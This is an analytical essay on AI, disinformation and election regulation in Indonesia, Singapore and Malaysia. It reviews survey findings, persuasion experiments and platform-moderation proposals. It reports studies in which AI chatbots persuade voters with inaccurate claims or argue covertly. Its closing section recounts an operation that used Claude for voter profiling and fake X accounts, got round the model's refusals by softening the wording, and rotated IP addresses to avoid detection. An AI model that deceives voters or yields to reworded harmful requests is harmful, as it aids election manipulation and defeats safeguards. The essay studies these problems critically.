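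The second finding does not establish whether the change in belief caused the change in voting intention, because interviewers recorded both at the same two sittings. For example, a woman might favour Prabowo in November and doubt that nepotism influenced the court ruling, but by February believe the story and favour Anies. She may have dropped Prabowo because of the story, or a poor debate may have put her off him, after which she found the story easier to accept. Her answers would be the same in both cases. A regression on the changes between the waves cannot separate these explanations or rule out a third factor behind both changes, such as disappointment with Widodo.

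The programme's research gives reason to take this seriously. Muhtadi and Wihardja argued that loyalty shapes belief. If so, people who change their loyalty should also change their beliefs, and the 2025 result would appear even if no story had changed anyone's vote. Belief and loyalty may influence each other, but then the size of each effect is unknown.

Researchers could run a stronger test with the existing data. Among voters who gave Prabowo the same score out of ten in November, they could check whether those who already believed the court story were more likely to have left him by February. That would at least establish that the belief came before the change of vote. A third round of interviews would be better, and the best option would be an experiment that exposed randomly chosen voters to a story or its correction.

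The finding on exposure may be the more useful of the two. A campaign can pay buzzers to spread a story but cannot make anyone believe it, so if more exposure did not change votes, the money was largely wasted. But it is hard to show that exposure had no effect. Some people hear a story only through its rebuttal, and a story that drives some voters away from a candidate may attract others, leaving no average change.

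Even if belief did affect votes, disinformation would not necessarily be the cause, because the finding concerns propaganda, which can be true. For example, a voter who turned away from Prabowo on learning who Gibran's uncle was would have been responding to a fact.

### Cartoons, a photo app and the campaign's own account

Prabowo's AI-made cartoons lie outside this analysis because they contained no claim that a voter could believe or reject. Indonesians called the chubby figure "gemoy", slang for cute. Soon and Wihardja describe the cartoons in 360info as subtle propaganda, which is harder to regulate than a false claim. The app that placed supporters in pictures with the candidates raised a more concrete concern because users had to provide personal information. Jalli and Wihardja warn in Fulcrum that a campaign could use this information for microtargeting, which means sending different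 political messages to different voters. They do not show that Prabowo's team did so.

Fulcrum's *How TikTok’s Visual Politics Shaped Indonesia’s 2024 Election* argues that TikTok did much to remake Prabowo's image. TikTok's algorithm favours emotional and visually rich posts, and the campaign supplied dances, memes and AI animations. Prabowo's digital coordinator, Noudhy Valdryno, gave a similar account at the ISEAS seminar in August 2024. He was well placed to know what the campaign did, but much less able to judge why it won, and he had an incentive to credit his own department.

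The swing voter results do not fit this story well. Once Lau and Wihardja controlled for other characteristics, Generation Z switchers leaned more towards Anies than older switchers did, while millennials and baby boomers were more likely than Generation Z to choose Prabowo. If the cartoons mainly won over the young, one would expect the opposite. Opinions of Prabowo's policies also improved more than opinions of his personality, which the cuddly cartoons should have helped. But the makeover may have had much of its effect before the first interviews, in which case neither comparison would detect that effect.

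### The forecast of personalised adverts and chatbots

In Fulcrum, Jalli and Wihardja predicted that the next campaigns would go much further, with deepfakes of candidates delivering messages tailored to each voter's data profile, and chatbots that would talk to voters one to one, adapt their personality to each voter and collect information. They thought such chatbots were likely to become "ubiquitous".

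AI is persuasive enough to sway voters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for British policy positions in text chats, then measured how far their partners' agreement shifted on a 100-point scale. AI shifted agreement by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate test, AI increased charity donations from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence relative to a neutral chat, more than three times the canvassers' increase of about 7 pence.

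The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of its claims. Unrestricted, it made around 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and listeners were largely unable to tell them apart. This is the study's most troubling result for elections, since a campaign would have little reason to stop its chatbot from making things up.

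Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign could lose less of this effect by talking to voters in its last week, but it would still need them to stay for the conversation, whereas the study's participants were paid volunteers. Their typical chat lasted 14 minutes.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can change the views of people who haven't agreed to a debate. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject arose. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert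 argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

Even a persuasive chatbot therefore needs the topic to come up before it can change anyone's mind. The covert version had to wait for that to happen, and a biased general-purpose assistant would face the same limit. A campaign bot on WhatsApp, which Indonesians already use heavily for election news, could raise the subject itself, but people could ignore the message. The trial also tested only one policy, and a candidate's name might come up far more often in the middle of an election.

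The case for tailoring messages is weaker. In an experiment by Argyle and colleagues (2025), AI-written messages changed attitudes and support for candidates, but neither microtargeting nor an interactive conversation did much better than one generic message. If that holds in Indonesia, data from a photo app would be less useful to a campaign than Jalli and Wihardja feared, though the campaign could still use it to decide whom to contact.

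By late 2026 the chatbots were in modest use, at least in the United States, so calling them "ubiquitous" was premature. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) describes campaigns trying AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is still no evidence that the effects seen in the laboratory occur in real politics. Campaigns rarely publish such evidence, so its absence proves little about any particular race.

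### Singapore's 2025 election

Singapore is richer and more tightly regulated than Indonesia. The Institute of Policy Studies and the National University of Singapore, not ISEAS, surveyed 2,071 citizens online between 5 and 20 May 2025, just after the general election. *Media and Internet Use During General Election 2025* (Soon, Pang and Quek, 2026) found that established news organisations were the leading source of election information there too, mostly through their websites and apps. Forty-nine per cent of respondents used these at least once a day, and 43.5 per cent used television. Among voters under 35, TikTok came second.

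Singaporeans trusted radio, newspapers and television most, including their online versions, and between 53 and 59 per cent called each trustworthy. Personal conversation ranked lower overall than in Indonesia, but it came first among people aged 60 and over. In that age group, 62 per cent trusted election information from colleagues on social networks and messaging apps.

Among the Singaporean respondents, 35.8 per cent said they had come across AI-manipulated content at least sometimes, and 64.3 per cent said rarely or never. The first figure is not comparable with the 23.2 per cent of Indonesians who had seen the Paloh clip, because the Indonesian interviewers played a particular fake, whereas the Singaporeans had to recall anything they had taken to be AI-made. Their answers would therefore leave out fakes that fooled them and include genuine videos they wrongly suspected. Soon and colleagues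 acknowledge that some people may not have recognised manipulated content when they saw it, and suggest that a new election law may also have deterred people from making it.

About 53 per cent were confident they could recognise manipulated content, but nobody tested whether they could. Soon and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people greatly overestimated this ability. Nearly two-thirds said deepfakes made it hard to know what to trust online, an effect fakes can have even on people who never believe one. Seventy per cent trusted the government to protect elections from the risks of AI, compared with 58 per cent for technology companies.

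Singaporean voters look far more settled than Indonesian ones, but the measures differ. Only 7.2 per cent of the Singaporeans whose votes could be compared had changed party since 2020, while 31 per cent of the Indonesian panel changed their answer in under three months. The Singapore figure depends on people remembering a vote from five years earlier, and some will have adjusted the memory to match their present choice. It is also a poor guide to how open they were to persuasion, since more than 46 per cent made up their minds after the campaign had begun, including 15 per cent on polling day.

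The sample also has too few declared opposition voters. Soon and colleagues note that 66.9 per cent of respondents reported voting for the ruling People's Action Party, close to its actual 65.6 per cent. But only 15.8 per cent reported an opposition vote, less than half the real share. Many opposition voters either did not take the survey or did not disclose their vote, so the figures for swing voters and for trust in the government probably over-represent the ruling party's supporters.

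## Proposals for Malaysia and for social media platforms

Malaysia last held a general election in November 2022, 11 days before ChatGPT launched (Zainul 2026, *Preparing for election campaigns in the age of AI*). People wrote the hateful and false posts of that campaign with little help from AI, so the proposals ISEAS researchers published in 2024 deal largely with problems that predate the technology.

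The fullest set comes from Jalli and Jamaluddin (2024), in *Fortifying the Ballot*. Jalli's co-author, Khairy Jamaluddin, is a former Malaysian health minister.

### Ethnic hate, missing fact-checkers and slow courts

After the 2022 election produced Malaysia's first hung parliament, calls for a second "May 13", a reference to the 1969 riots between Malays and Chinese, trended on TikTok. Some users threatened a repeat if the mainly Chinese Democratic Action Party entered government. Other videos called Chinese candidates communists, while messages among Chinese voters warned against supporting anyone who was not Chinese. Moderators struggled to catch much of this because it was in local languages and dialects.

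Jalli and Jamaluddin cite a count by the Centre for Independent Journalism, a Malaysian group, as evidence of scale. The group found 99,563 messages on common hate speech subjects across four platforms in the weeks from 20 October 2022, compared with 55,000 over a longer period in August and September. One would expect such a rise when a campaign turns to race and religion. The count includes any message that touched on the hate speech subjects, and it doesn't measure whether any voters changed sides.

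Two of the country's leading fact-checking services, Sebenarnya.my and MyCheck, told Jalli and Jamaluddin that they do not check political content. JomCheck, an alliance of academics, media and civil society groups founded in 2022, did check claims during the election, but it attracted little attention on social media. It depends on grants, and one of its main founders is a public university, whose staff are not allowed to make public statements that could embarrass the government.

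Courts are too slow to help much during a campaign. A defamation case between the politicians Dzulkefly Ahmad and Najib Razak began in 2021 and was not due for trial until June 2024. Jalli and Jamaluddin contrast this with Meta, which in August 2024 quickly apologised and restored posts by Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim about the killing of a Hamas leader, after officials had met its representatives. This suggests that platforms can act fast, but Meta was responding to a government's complaint about the prime minister's own posts, so any plan that gives the government more leverage calls for caution.

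### The proposals for Malaysia

Jalli and Jamaluddin propose a fact-checking body that works all year, is independent of the state and political parties, and checks candidates' statements as well as social media posts. It would work with the Election Commission, civil society and scholars. They cite experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom as evidence that fact-checking works.

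They do not say who would pay for the body, though they regard JomCheck's reliance on grants as a weakness. The commission is also part of the state, so working closely with it could compromise the independence they want. A larger difficulty is that fact-checkers can do little about the worst material from 2022, because a threat of another May 13 contains no factual claim to correct.

The paper proposes using AI tools that understand local languages and dialects to cope with the volume of false posts. Malaysian start-ups would build the language models with grants from government and business, and an impartial body would oversee the money. Fact-checkers already use AI to transcribe, translate and search, but people would still decide which sources count as authentic. Jalli and Jamaluddin were cautious about AI's ability in smaller languages. Models have improved a lot since then, and it may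 now be cheaper to adapt an existing one than to build one from scratch.

For elections, the commission would give every contesting party strict instructions on the use of AI, including limits on using personal data to target political messages. A party that broke these instructions would face penalties under the amended Personal Data Protection Act of up to RM1 million in fines and up to three years in prison. This is the paper's most concrete proposal, but it targets parties and would be harder to enforce against a contractor abroad.

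Jalli and Jamaluddin also want faster content moderation and legal proceedings, and stricter penalties for deliberately spreading false information. They would require platforms to publish their moderation policies, update them as threats change, and explain post removals and account suspensions. They welcome the government's plan to license platforms with more than eight million users.

Finally, schools and universities would teach media literacy at every level, covering critical thinking, fact-checking and how false stories spread. Libraries and community centres would run workshops for adults, especially older people.

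### Duties for platforms

After the Indonesian election, Jalli and Wihardja made three broader demands in Fulcrum. Governments should require labels on AI-generated political content and hold social media companies accountable for spreading it. Regulation should cover the whole chain, from the people who make such content to those who spread it and the voters who receive it, with more attention to the early stages. Researchers should also have access to data and algorithms that the companies now withhold.

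Labels would suit material that a campaign openly makes with AI, such as Prabowo's cartoons or Golkar's Suharto video. But someone who forges a leaked conversation will not label it, and voters who are used to labels may then think it is real. Some voters would also need the label explained, because nearly half of the Indonesian respondents were unaware of video-editing software, according to 360info. Data access seems the most useful of the demands, because researchers could use it to find out how many people saw a fake and whether a label made any difference.

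Jalli (2024), in *Holding Social Media Companies Accountable for Enabling Hate and Disinformation*, blames the companies' business model, because platforms earn money from attention and inflammatory posts attract it. Jalli argues that voluntary self-regulation has failed and proposes fines for repeated failures to enforce content policies. Companies would also have to spend a minimum share of revenue on moderation, especially in languages other than English, and undergo regular independent audits with published findings. They might also lose some legal protection if their algorithms systematically amplified hate or disinformation.

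Part of the evidence comes from a 2022 test in which the campaign group Global Witness and researchers at New York University submitted 20 adverts with false or misleading election messages to several platforms, half in English and half in Spanish. TikTok failed to catch 90 per cent of them, while YouTube and Facebook blocked most. More spending on smaller languages would not have prevented TikTok's failure. Audits look more promising, since an auditor could repeat the test in Malay before each election.

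Fines could lead companies to remove too much, because they would pay for every harmful post they leave up but nothing for legitimate posts they take down. Jalli's July paper gives this risk little weight and treats the companies' appeals to free expression as a doubtful excuse. The September paper with Jamaluddin takes the risk more seriously.

Jalli would also like ASEAN, the regional association of states, to develop common standards, but thinks its members are most likely to agree on online exploitation, the protection of minors and violent extremism. These topics do not include election propaganda, which officials in some member states pay for.

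### Sharing control of content moderation

Beltsazar Krisetya takes a more technical approach in Fulcrum's *From Principles to Protocols*, adapted from a 2025 Perspective paper. Krisetya breaks moderation into separate tools, whereas policymakers often talk about "the algorithm" as if it were one thing. Krisetya then sorts the tools by who controls them and whether they can handle borderline content, which may be harmful without being illegal.

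| | Works only for clearly illegal content | Promising for borderline content |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders contribute | Matching known files; deepfake detection | Community notes; fact-checkers working with moderators |
| Platform keeps control | Keyword filters; video and audio scanning | Language models; in-house moderators; detection of coordinated fake accounts |

Companies already cooperate on content that is easy to identify. One company can turn a known terrorist video into a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and others can block matching files without exchanging the video. A political rumour has no stable hash because people keep rewording it. Community notes, which let users add context to a post, can deal with rumours but often arrive after a post has spread. When Krisetya wrote, Meta used them only in the United States.

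Krisetya proposes "partnership by design", in which governments would specify which tools outsiders should help to shape, and platforms would lead in making the standards practical. For example, a platform that used a language model to judge a post would have to show which words or context led to the decision. Such explanations would help users to appeal, though a model's stated reasons are not always what produced its answer.

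Krisetya offers the idea to "provoke, rather than prescribe". He sees an impasse in which platforms are reluctant to disclose more without legal protection, and regulators cannot write good technical rules without that disclosure. Krisetya also thinks Southeast Asian countries have little leverage over American and Chinese companies. The Malaysian cases suggest that governments have more leverage over particular posts than over how moderation works. Meta restored Anwar's posts, and TikTok removed thousands of posts and videos after Malaysia summoned its parent company in 2022.

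### Doubts about the problem and the remedies

Several speakers at the institute's August 2024 seminar questioned parts of this case. Benjamin Loh, a visiting fellow who had studied media and political literacy in Malaysia, found that media literacy was stronger than people often assume. Most Malaysian internet users did some basic fact-checking, and long-standing online communities resisted astroturfing, in which organised campaigns pose as spontaneous public opinion. Loh found that political literacy was weaker and that communities were susceptible to polarising rhetoric. The ISEAS summary does not describe his sample or method.

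If Loh is right, lessons in spotting fakes would teach many Malaysians a skill they already use. Someone can check a quotation correctly and still believe that Chinese politicians threaten the Malays. Lessons on how government works and how politicians frame issues might help more. Soon and Wihardja, writing in 360info, call for this kind of civic and political literacy.

Masato Kajimoto, a journalism professor at the University of Hong Kong, questioned how much misinformation affects events. He wanted evidence of its impact and more attention to the polarisation and prejudice that lead people to believe it. The Malaysian paper is open to this criticism, since Jalli and Jamaluddin describe a "profound" effect on trust and division but do not measure it. However, threats of ethnic violence can frighten people without changing any votes, so platforms have reason to remove them even if Kajimoto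 is right to doubt misinformation's wider effects.

Meta's representative, Meg Chang, defended the company's record by citing the large number of bot accounts it had banned and its spending on moderation. These figures show effort, but not how many bot accounts the company missed, which outside audits could help establish. Meta's policies have since changed. Internet Society's *The Future of Content Moderation in Southeast Asia* (2025) records a regional panel held the following February on what recent changes, particularly at Facebook, meant for human rights.

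### Licensing and the Online Safety Act in Malaysia

The Malaysian government had already authorised a licensing framework for messaging and social media services in March 2024, before either Malaysian proposal appeared, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *New regulations take effect in Malaysia*. From January 2025, services with at least eight million users in the country needed a licence from the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC). TikTok and WeChat had theirs on the first day, while Meta and Telegram were still going through the process.

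The regulator justified licensing by citing crimes such as scams, cyberbullying and sexual offences against children, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia Introduces Licensing for Social Media and Internet Messaging Services*. After a "bumpy experience" with registration, as Malaysiakini's *Automatic licensing under MCMC for social media platforms on Jan 1* (2025) called it, the government decided to treat every service above the threshold as licensed from January 2026.

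The Online Safety Act 2025 took effect on the same day. It imposes duties on licensed services and does not apply to individual users. Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety Act including content moderation regulation enters into force* lists child sexual abuse material, financial fraud, harassment and incitement to violence or terrorism among the harms the Act covers. A call for another May 13 might well count as incitement, but a false story about a candidate does not clearly fit any of these categories.

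Services must reduce users' exposure to harmful content and give them a way to report it. A code the regulator issued in mid-2026 sets the outcomes they must achieve and leaves them some choice of method, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MCMC issues Risk Mitigation Code and Child Protection Code* (2026). They have until 28 December to file their safety plans, as The Star's *Licensed platform service providers must submit online safety plans by Dec 28* (2026) reports.

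These laws give the state considerable power over the companies. Sutrisno (2026), in *Sekat akses, gantung lesen pengendali platform ingkar ONSA*, reports that platforms that defy the Act's rules on users under 16 risk losing their licences and having their services blocked. The Star's *Over 47,000 cyberbullying posts flagged by MCMC* (2026) reports that the regulator asked platforms to remove 47,412 posts between January and late October, 81 per cent of them on TikTok. Both examples concern safety rather than political speech, but a company that could lose its licence also has a strong reason to comply when a government complains about a critic.

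Jalli and Jamaluddin anticipated this risk. They wrote that the government must enforce licensing with "utmost care" and that moderation rules should target specific harms defined by established law and preserve diverse viewpoints. The duty to explain removals is meant to protect users from arbitrary decisions.

These safeguards are sensible but incomplete. They require explanations from the companies but not from the officials who request removals, so the government should also publish its requests and its reasons. Established law can also be broad. Jalli and Jamaluddin list the Sedition Act 1948 among Malaysia's tools against falsehood, and governments have long used that law against political critics. Krisetya suggests separate laws for illegal and borderline content, as in Singapore. That would make the rules clearer but would not by itself limit the government, since Singapore's law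 on online falsehoods lets ministers order corrections.

### New election rules in Singapore and Indonesia

In 2024, Singapore passed the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act, which bans manipulated election content, instead of requiring labels, if it realistically shows candidates saying or doing things they did not. A similar rule could cover fakes that flatter candidates as well as those that attack them, which matters because Prabowo's faked Arabic speech was meant to help him. It would be less effective against fakes that circulate months before the campaign.

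Indonesia's election and electronic information laws did not regulate generative AI during the 2024 vote. 360info reports that in January 2025, nearly a year after the election, a court prohibited excessive alteration of candidates' images. Because the ruling concerns images, it may not apply to the faked audio recording of a conversation between Anies and Paloh. It is also unclear when a cartoon becomes an excessive alteration.

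### The Malaysian voter-targeting system

Jalli and Jamaluddin saw no strong sign in 2024 that Malaysian campaigns were widely using AI, but considered widespread use highly likely in the near future. They expected AI to identify the vulnerabilities of particular groups and tailor disinformation to them, which they thought could work better than broad propaganda.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes an account that used the company's model, Claude, to build and run a commercial election-manipulation platform aimed mainly at Malaysia. Anthropic linked the operation to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to the platform.

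The operators loaded the system with census and electoral data, including millions of voter records, to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The system focused on race, religion and royalty. It also managed about a thousand fake accounts on X. It made each account look genuine for a while before using it, and regularly changed the account's IP address to avoid detection.

A fake news site called Malaysia Pulse published real Malaysian reporting that Claude had rewritten. It also published articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media with their origin removed. The operators also produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. Claude refused some requests, including one after it had identified a document as political defamation, but the operators softened the wording and continued.

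The forecast was therefore right about what people would build. Its prediction about influence remains unproven, because Anthropic found no evidence that the material spread beyond the fake network into authentic communities. The operators' dashboard showed figures in the millions for a senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them. Clients could also set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request sought a million for the prime minister's account. Anthropic gives no example of a tailored message reaching a real voter, and in the experiment by Argyle and colleagues, microtargeting did little better than one generic message.

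Anthropic has an interest in how people see the misuse of its product, and outsiders cannot inspect its records. Its account is somewhat more credible because Anthropic admits that the operators got around refusals and does not claim a large effect.

The case also shows gaps in the 2024 proposals. Instructions to political parties would not bind a seller in Istanbul. Malaysia's licensing rules would apply to X only if it had eight million users there. Detecting coordinated fake accounts is one of the tasks that Krisetya found platforms reserve for themselves. Jalli and Wihardja's call to regulate the whole chain suits this case better, since it could reach both the companies that sell such services and the developers whose models they use.

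Anthropic removed the account. In Malaysia, the youth wing of the Malaysian Chinese Association and the Barisan Nasional coalition called for a joint investigation and stronger laws (The Straits Times, *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA*, 2026). The government asked Anthropic for information (Tjekdet, *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda*, 2026). On 23 November, the deputy communications minister told parliament that the regulator was still waiting for a reply and had made no further progress (Morden, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*, 2026).

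The regulator is in an awkward position to investigate because Anthropic found that the operators had sought a contract with the regulator, apparently without success, and had received a request to inflate the prime minister's views. There is no evidence that the regulator or the prime minister commissioned any of this work, but an inquiry independent of both would be easier to trust, particularly with a general election upcoming.
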